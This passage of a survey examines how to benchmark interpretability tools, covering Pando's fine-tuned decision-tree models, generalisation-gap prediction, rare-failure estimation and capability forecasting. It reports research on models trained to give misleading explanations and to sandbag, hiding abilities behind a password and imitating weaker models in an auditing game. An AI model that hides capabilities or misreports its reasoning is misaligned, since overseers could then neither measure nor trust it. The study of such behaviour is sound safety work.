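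The proof starts with an ideal predictor, which always picks the more probable answer. If p is the probability of "yes" given the information available to the predictor, its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance of p from ½. The tool's output changes p to p′, which can't raise accuracy by more than the average size of the change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the information the output provides. Averaging over all cases gives the bound.

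This limit applies to ideal predictors, and real readers can gain more. Someone who has overlooked a pattern in the ten answers may gain a lot from a tool that points it out, although an ideal predictor would gain nothing.

### How *Pando* controls what a model gives away

*Pando* addresses the elicitation confounder by controlling which descriptions of themselves the models have learned to output. Zhong and colleagues invented three tasks: deciding whether to buy a car, to watch a film, and to break a safety policy. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with numbers (such as price). For each model, they drew a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 3 checks three of the ten fields before it reaches yes or no, and the order can differ between branches.

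They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and kept only models that reached more than 95% accuracy. The models fall into three groups:

- Models with faithful explanations learned to name the fields they really used.
- Models with no explanations learned only to say yes or no.
- Models with misleading explanations learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields.

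There are 20 models for each combination of task, depth and group, for a total of 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 720 models. Because the rules are random, knowing about cars doesn't help a reader guess the model's output for a given car.

Each audit starts with the model's answers to ten random inputs. GPT-5.1 reads these answers and one tool's output on the same inputs, then guesses the rule the model follows. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of its answers that match the model's. One black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, replaces the tool's output with the model's own explanation. The model produces this explanation by continuing a reply that researchers have started with "yes, because" or "no, because".

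The table shows average accuracy in percent. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
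| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with votes among decision trees instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations were faithful, they predicted the models' answers better than any tool did. When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching reached 79.7%, compared with 75.0% for the ten answers alone. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing scored near or slightly below that baseline.

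The two successful tools, gradient attribution and relevance patching, are both attribution methods. Gradient attribution calculates how strongly a small change to each token's representation would shift the balance between yes and no. Relevance patching uses a modified version of the same calculation. Both then add up the token scores in each field.

Relevance patching improved predictions less when the rule was harder. Without explanations, it led the baseline by 6.5 points at depth 2 (90.4% against 83.9%) but by only 3.6 points at depth 4 (60.8% against 57.2%). It had a larger lead in identifying which fields mattered. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false fields, was 16.8 points higher on average and 22.7 points higher at depth 4. Much of this gain didn't carry over to the final predictions, because a tree of depth 4 has 15 decision points and ten examples are too few to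 work out all the thresholds.

The results in the table also suggest that the tools' real advantage is smaller than it looks. The models with no explanation training produced continuations that were mostly empty or made up, but some contained relevant information. Adding these continuations raised accuracy slightly, to 76.4%, which cuts relevance patching's lead to 3.3 points.

The last row of the table is a baseline in which a program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten answers, and combined the predictions of the rest by vote. It used no information from inside the model, but it beat GPT-5.1 working from the same ten answers and nearly matched relevance patching on the misleading models, with 78.5% against 78.7%. The program had an unfair advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree. Even so, its score shows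 that the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so part of the gain from relevance patching may have come from help with reasoning.

### What the tools were reading

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For 80 of the car-buying models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores for the two-valued fields came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it, which is the only one of the three that helps to recover the rule.

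Whether the rule used the field accounted for 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores and 19.0% in gradient attribution scores. It accounted for 2.3% in logit lens scores, where which field it was accounted for 46.8%, and for at most 2.1% in any SAE variant. The SAE features detected that the text was about cars whatever the rule was. In one variant, the feature descriptions mentioned a car's condition 123 times on average when the rule used it and 110 when it didn't. The researchers conclude that these tools mostly detect how the model represents the task, while the gradient methods detect what it does with each field.

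For example, the model's rule was to buy any used car, and one input was a used white BMW from 2016. Relevance patching scored the car's condition highest, with price fairly close behind, whereas one of the strongest SAE features in the last layer was described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions".

### An automated search for a better method

The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best variant reached 82.7% on the car-buying models that Claude Code had used for development, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. On the other two tasks it reached 80.6%, compared with 79.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

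The agent tried and discarded SAE features, attention weights and probes. After it adopted relevance patching, its main improvements were to how GPT-5.1 received and checked the evidence. For example, the agent listed simple candidate rules that fitted the ten answers and told GPT-5.1 to test its rule against every example. These changes helped GPT-5.1 reason but used no new source of information inside the model being studied. Zhong and colleagues suggest that larger gains may need substantially new methods.

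### How far the results generalise

*Pando* suited the gradient methods because every field corresponds to particular words in the prompt, so adding up the scores of those words is a natural way to measure the field's importance. This would be harder for a concept that no single word expresses, such as whether a user seems trustworthy.

Some of the other tools may have been tested under unfavourable conditions. The SAEs came from the original Gemma model, and the light fine-tuning that added the rules may not have changed the features those SAEs had learned. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't help the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how its makers trained it, so another training method might have produced a different ranking.

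With only three queries, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the baseline on the models with absent or misleading explanations. The gap narrowed as the number of queries rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed at real audits. The argument is convincing for any tool whose makers say it should reveal which inputs drive a decision. It is weaker for SAEs, which might do better on behaviour that a model learned in its original training, when the features that SAEs describe were forming.

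## Predicting generalisation loss and rare failures

A tool can predict how often a network will be wrong over many inputs, rather than its answer to one input. It uses the weights, the activations on known inputs and usually the training data to predict a single number, such as the error rate on fresh data. Researchers who have fresh data can easily check this number, but they have little need for the tool because they can measure the number directly.

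### The held-out set as a rival

Generalisation loss is a model's average error on fresh data from a stated distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between that error and the error on the training data. The usual way to measure either is with a held-out set. If the true error rate is p and the held-out set has n examples, chance typically shifts the measured rate by about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

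If a classifier gets 5% of its answers wrong, testing it on 10,000 held-out examples estimates its error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. This works for any network, regardless of its internals. An interpretability tool whose prediction is off by half a percentage point is less accurate than this quick test.

A tool is more useful where the held-out set is missing or inadequate. Data may be so scarce that developers want every example for training. The network may also have to work on inputs from a distribution that nobody has sampled, such as scans from a machine that hospitals haven't bought yet. The ground truth is then uncertain too, because a benchmark designer can collect labelled data for one such change, but a tool that predicts the error after that change may fail after another. Some failures are also too rare to appear in any sample that researchers can realistically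 collect.

### A competition to predict the generalisation gap

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, described a contest at the NeurIPS conference, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Each entry was a program that took a trained image classifier and its training data and returned a number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Only the order of the numbers counted. The organisers measured the true gaps on images that the programs never received.

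Each collection of networks was trained on one set of images, with settings that varied between networks. One collection, trained on photographs of house numbers, covered all 54 combinations of three depths, three levels of dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), two levels of weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and three batch sizes (the number of examples per update). The organisers trained the networks until they fitted the training images almost perfectly, so training accuracy did little to distinguish them. Yet accuracy on new images could differ by up to 20 points between two networks with the same architecture. Entrants could experiment on two collections and get public scores on two more, but the organisers chose the winner using four hidden collections.

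A measure can predict the generalisation gap in such a collection merely because both depend on the same training setting. For example, if small batches led to both better generalisation and larger weights, the size of the weights would predict the gap even if it had no effect on the gap.

To guard against this, the organisers compared networks within groups that shared some settings. For each pair of networks in a group, let G record which one has the larger gap and M which one the measure ranks higher. With S standing for the shared settings, the score is

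I(G; M | S) / H(G | S).

The numerator is the conditional mutual information between the measure's ordering and the true ordering, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the true ordering. The organisers repeated this calculation for different choices of shared settings and kept the lowest result. A measure that only detects batch size would score close to zero, because it could not distinguish between networks with the same batch size.

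A measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly within every group scores only about 0.19, and one that orders 90% correctly scores about 0.53. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a score of 1 indicates a strong possibility of a causal relationship between the measure and the gap. But the grouping controls only for settings that the organisers varied and recorded, so even with a score of 1 the two could share some other cause, such as the random weights a network started from.

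*Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) describes the winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, as a combination of two measures. The first is the network's accuracy on blends of training images, which can be computed without looking inside the network. The second, the Davies–Bouldin index, measures how compact and well separated the classes are in the network's internal representations.

After the contest, other researchers found that accuracy on a synthetic test set also predicts generalisation very well. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) calls this useful in practice but objects that it doesn't link generalisation to any property of the model. The method is a held-out test with artificial examples, and testing on blended images is similar. The competition therefore produced good ways to predict generalisation without held-out data, but a high score was weak evidence of understanding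 why models generalise.

A predictor could also use the weights alone. One design is to train a second model on many networks of known accuracy, so that it predicts accuracy from weights. This makes the problem of shared settings worse, because the second model may learn to detect the traces that good training settings leave in the weights. A fair test would need networks from training recipes absent from the second model's training data, again compared within groups that share settings.

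### Error on unfamiliar data

A small held-out sample of the old data is not enough to predict a network's loss on new data that differ from the old. Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that could be solved by several different rules, and found that independently trained networks clustered around a few systematic rules. This made prediction easier, because a researcher only had to tell which of the known rules a network had learned to predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs, and so how often it would be wrong. A network that followed a mixture of rules, or a rule that no researcher had thought of, would be harder to predict.

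Li and colleagues treated attention patterns as signs of a rule, not as its cause. By contrast, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) cites 2025 work by Huang, Tao and colleagues reporting that causal mechanisms inside language models robustly predict the models' behaviour on unfamiliar data. Causes have an advantage in principle, because a sign may stop accompanying the rule when the data or the training method changes. Until that happens, a benchmark that scores only the predictions will score both the same.

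### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations more strictly by using an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

A set of 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, were trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all, so the exact accuracy was known. It averaged 99.92%.

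The network has one attention head, which gives each of the four numbers a weight that rises steeply with the number's size, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 40. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the largest number dominates. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

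Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues approximated the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work, while running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still gives a bound well above zero. If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the program has to assume that part lowers accuracy as much as it possibly could.

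One proof, for example, uses the fact that the order of the four numbers hardly matters. The program checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), allows for the worst-case effect of order, and infers the answers to the remaining inputs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table gives the average results for some of them.

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
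|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of the errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. In general, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

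The proofs in the last two rows use much the same explanation, but one proves twice the accuracy of the other because it treats errors more cleverly. In another pair of proofs, a similar change raised the proved accuracy from 0.0003% to 63.3%. A low bound may therefore come from a wrong explanation or from a clumsy proof, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the bound as a score.

It may also come from small irregularities in the weights that no one can explain. These have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them, and the assumed error grows quickly from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for the method. The problem is likely to be worse in larger networks, which have many more components.

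*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, whichever tool produced it. Their main strength is that a false explanation can't produce a false bound. Sampling is a much better way to estimate accuracy, however. Testing one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, without any explanation of the network. But such a sample would contain only about eight of the network's mistakes, and it would probably miss a kind of mistake that occurs once in a million inputs.

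### Failures too rare to count

If a failure has probability p, then n random samples should contain about np failures, and chance moves this count up or down by about √(np). The relative error of the estimated probability is therefore about

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, so estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate takes 100 million samples, and estimating a one-in-a-billion rate takes 100 billion.

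Wu and Hilton (2024) turned this difficulty into a benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They give two reasons why failures that never appear in training matter. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it did during training, and inputs that were rare may become common, for instance when users look for prompts that bypass its safeguards.

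The general problem is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output is a failure. In the benchmark, M is a transformer with one, two or four layers, and a "failure" is simply that the model ranks one particular token first as the next token. D is one of eight recipes for random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Each token is drawn independently, so the text makes no sense.

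To obtain the ground truth, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

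Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the failure more common and corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a certain input 1,000 times as likely, each failure on that input counts as only a thousandth of a failure. The first method uses gradients to find which tokens at each position make the failure more likely, treating the positions separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

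The other two methods extrapolate from activations and don't need to find any failures. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each of 65,536 final-layer activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD calculates the share that would produce the target token. The estimate is sound only if the two parts vary independently.

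Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the rule punishes underestimates more. Because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

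| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, and every other method beat it. Importance sampling did best at all three model sizes, with the random-walk version ahead in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, which suggests that its assumption of independence caused the remaining error.

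Both winning methods use gradients, so they need access to the weights, but neither shows how the model works. They resemble red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton still think estimating the probability without such a search is promising, because it can be easy even when finding an input is hopeless. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result. Anyone who knows the model does this can estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the output as random.

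The benchmark is very unlike the failures that worry people. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, but a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens, none of which has to be unusual.

### A different score and a different winner

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with the same models, distributions and ground truth. They object that the adjustment formula relies on true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. Without the adjustment, both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

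To score such estimates, they use

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q,

and give rarer targets more weight so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 they count about the same, and with α = 2 and ε = 0 the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's.

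Parulekar and Liu also added a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine stages, with one case in ten surviving each stage. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. It then multiplies the survival rates to get the estimate.

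With α = 1.5, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat the new method. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which protects it from the heavy penalty for underestimates. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer a method that overestimates, but someone with limited time to investigate alarms might not. Benchmark designers have to settle this preference in advance, since otherwise they can determine which method wins through their choice of α.

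The ground truth is unreliable for the lowest probabilities. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases, so the estimate has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this is small compared with the differences in error from token to token, so it doesn't explain the methods' overall behaviour. It does affect scores for the rarest tokens, which the benchmark is meant to test. Methods that work on activations may also rely on extreme activations that don't correspond to any possible text.

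Some newer methods deal with more realistic failures. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change, as in importance sampling. The method estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, using far fewer samples than plain sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) use the pattern of risk in a smaller test to forecast how the risk will grow at the scale of deployment.

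### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made it a goal to compete with sampling by understanding a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. That estimate would be very rough, since each condition would turn up about once. With 100 million runs for each condition, the relative error would fall to about 17%, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of the runs that sampling needs.

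The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Sampling can't easily check a tool's finding that the conditions are independent.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of weights. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it has tried are typical of the rest. The explanation would be in a formal language and might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. A tool could therefore find such explanations without helping people understand the network,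 which is the aim of most interpretability research.

The first version of the principle allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Any benchmark that scores a tool on its estimate of a single number has the same loophole, and the same fix would work.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the simplest case, untrained networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Without running any inputs through the network, the method calculates how each layer changes the averages, spread and correlations of the activations. For more precision, it also calculates their departures from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method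 was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their method's advantage over sampling grows with width. If the required error is small enough, their method reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε² for a network of width n, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers only random weights and certain simple activation functions. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and ARC hopes to learn how to follow that structure as it forms during training.

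### An open contest against sampling

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened this problem to anyone, using any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each entry receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activation of every neuron, within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd scores the final layer by

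mean squared error × max(0.5, operations used / operations allowed),

so an entry can at most halve its score by using less computation. The ground truth again comes from sampling, with one billion inputs per network. As AIcrowd's *ground truth* explains, even a perfect estimator would have a small error when measured against this reference.

The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. This shows that sampling is hard to beat, even for entrants with access to every weight and the incentive of a prize. It doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which concerned the best possible algorithms, not the best that entrants could find in a few weeks.

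For the second phase, which closed to entries in October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods like ARC's a better chance. This suits a contest meant to improve those methods, but a win for them in this phase would be evidence only about wide, fairly shallow networks.

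## Predicting downstream capabilities

Generalisation loss describes a network as it is, but developers also want to know what it will be able to do after further training. They usually pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it for particular tasks, saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A tool that could predict the finished model's abilities from a checkpoint would save a lot of computing power and might warn of a dangerous ability before it appears.

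### Three versions of the task

In checkpoint selection, a tool predicts how well each of several checkpoints will score on a task after fine-tuning. Researchers get the ground truth by fine-tuning and testing every checkpoint, which requires one training run per checkpoint for each task. Light fine-tuning can take less than an hour on one graphics processor, and in that case a tool is worth using only if it needs very little compute.

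A tool can also forecast when an ability will appear during training. The ground truth is the first training step at which the model passes a fixed threshold on a test of that ability. The model may take weeks to reach the threshold or may never reach it, and finding out requires a whole training run.

Finally, a tool can look for abilities that a model already has but doesn't show in ordinary tests, either because the testers asked in the wrong way or because the model learned to hide them. The ground truth is the best score that anyone could get from the model. We can't know in advance when that score will be found or how much work it will take, since someone may always find a better way of asking.

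### Why a measured score is a lower bound

A test score shows what a model did with one prompt after one course of training. Suppose a tool predicts that a checkpoint will reach 70% on a chemistry exam after fine-tuning, and it reaches 55%. The benchmark records an error of 15 points. If another team then fine-tunes the same checkpoint on better examples and gets 70%, the tool's prediction was right. More effort at prompting and training can raise the best known score but can't lower it, so a benchmark built with little such effort will favour tools that underestimate abilities, which is worse than overestimating them when the abilities are dangerous.

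One remedy is to predict the score under a fixed training recipe. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) gave every checkpoint the same further training before testing its skill at using software tools. A prediction for each checkpoint therefore has a definite right answer, but only for that recipe. This is enough for choosing between checkpoints but not for ruling out a dangerous ability, because someone else may use a better recipe.

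Models trained to hide a known ability offer another partial solution. Researchers take a model that can do a task and train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the ability by including the password. They then test whether an interpretability tool can detect, without the password, if the model has a hidden ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a contest between two teams to test whether hidden abilities can be detected. The first team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might cause false alarms. The second team could question the models and examine their activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless.

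Questioning failed because the models hiding their capabilities had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. Deception probes correctly flagged one of these models, but also reacted to the harmless models' odd behavior. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly notes that such probes work better on some models than others and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

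The second team did slightly better once it could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both hiding models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, because their first scores were also only lower bounds on what they could do. Even the score with the password is a lower bound, because it shows only what the researchers managed to measure. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked by a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons.

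### Choosing between fifty models

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) treated checkpoint selection as the task of predicting which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. They drew the pairs from 50 language models of one billion parameters (weights) each, pretrained with different data, objectives and other settings.

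Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Among these models of equal size, the one with lower perplexity performed better in only 33% to 38% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. One possible reason is that models pretrained with different objectives have had different amounts of practice at the kind of prediction that perplexity measures. Lower perplexity does go with better performance when researchers compare models of different sizes.

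Other measurements from pretraining did much better than perplexity. The best single one picked the right model in 70% to 77% of pairs. A learned combination was right 73% to 75% of the time on models not used to fit it. None of these predictors used the models' internals, so an interpretability tool would have to beat about 75% here, and beating perplexity alone would show very little.

Fifty models make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, but each model appears in 49 of them, so one unlucky fine-tuning run can change 49 answers at once. If the pairs were independent, chance would typically shift a score of 75% by

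√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,225) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. In the worst case, the 50 models provide no more information than 25 separate pairs, and the figure is 8.7 points. The truth lies somewhere between, and researchers can estimate it by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole models and recalculating the score. Until they do, a tool that scores 77% may be no better than one that scores 73%.

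### Predictions that don't use internals

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters and training data. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, extended them to test scores. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and fitted two curves for each test. The first gives the loss on the correct answers,

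L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy.

Training this "ladder" of small models took about 1% of the computing power used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the ladder predicted 48.4% for the smaller target, which scored 49.0%. Its predictions were within about two points on four of the eight tests. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the error was more than 10 points.

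A ladder of small models can predict performance on a test only if those models already show some progress on it. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests on which their small models didn't improve steadily. They also avoided asking models to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, because models can't do this until they have several billion parameters. Interpretability tools could help more with predicting abilities like this, which small models lack.

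Abilities can also be predicted without interpretability tools. Fine-tuning on a task makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024) that measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. The resulting formula, based only on small models, could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Loss can also be informative, as *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that certain abilities to recall a sequence appeared at about the same held-out loss in models of different sizes.

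Statistical models of test scores borrow a method from exams for people. Item response theory assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ))),

where α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, fitted a version with several abilities per model to the answers of 65 language models. From a new model's answers to only 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tests with an average error below 7 percentage points.

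This method estimates present abilities, so forecasting later ones would take an extra step. It would probably also fail on the models in the auditing contest that hide their abilities, because a model that imitates a weaker one would get the weaker model's estimate.

*MobileLLM-R2* supplies one version of the extra step, a formula that uses 20 test scores from a checkpoint to predict how well it will use software tools after further training. The developers fitted the formula to checkpoints from before step 500,000 and tested it on later ones, as a real forecast would require. But with a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, one training run provides only about nine examples for learning how much each of the 20 scores matters. Developers can also skip the forecast and test an unfinished model's abilities directly, as in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026).

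### Choosing checkpoints by their weights

There is little evidence that interpretability tools beat these rivals, partly because few studies include them. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, proposed choosing checkpoints by free energy, a quantity estimated from the weights and the pretraining data. For a checkpoint with loss L on n training examples, it is roughly

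nL + λ log n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, is lower when more of the nearby weight settings have almost equally low loss. If two checkpoints have the same loss, the one with lower λ has lower free energy. Munn and Wei argue that fine-tuning should improve that checkpoint more easily because it has more good settings nearby.

They pretrained small image classifiers on 64 kinds of object and fine-tuned them on new kinds. The correlation between free energy and accuracy after fine-tuning was −0.82 with plenty of examples of the new kinds and −0.89 with only five of each. Two other internal measures had weaker correlations, and pretraining loss was often nearly the same for all checkpoints.

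These correlations might be confounded, a weakness they share with many predictors of the generalisation gap. Munn and Wei varied free energy by changing the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how far each update continues in the direction of earlier ones), and any of these settings might improve fine-tuning for some other reason. The comparison also lacked a behavioural baseline that takes little compute, such as a short trial of fine-tuning. Even a perfect free-energy score would not show which abilities a checkpoint has.

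### Warning signs inside the network

For abilities that appear during training, researchers look for progress measures. These are numbers computed from a network's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms, before the behaviour changes. The best-known example comes from networks that learn modular addition. These networks fit their training examples early but fail on new ones for a long time, then improve suddenly. The circuit for the general method grows throughout the delay.

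Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then go back through the saved checkpoints, so they can't use this approach on a mechanism that hasn't formed yet.

Some sudden improvements also come from the choice of test. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole answer is right about 3% of the time. At 90% per token, it is right about 35% of the time. Steady progress on tokens then looks like a sudden new ability. Barez and colleagues note that other jumps do show up in smooth measures. A benchmark should therefore check whether a jump remains when performance is measured smoothly.

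Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scored real forecasts of when transformers learn induction (completing A B C A B with C). Induction has two components, and the one that passes information to the next position forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. When the first component reached a certain strength, the forecasting rule predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later.

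Alarms based on the internal signal came in almost exactly the order in which the networks acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Alarms based on training loss had the same correlation, but they typically came only 50 steps before induction, compared with 975 for the internal signal. A benchmark that scored only the ranking would have given both methods the same score. However, the loss alarm used a simple threshold, and a rule that extrapolated the loss curve might have given more notice.

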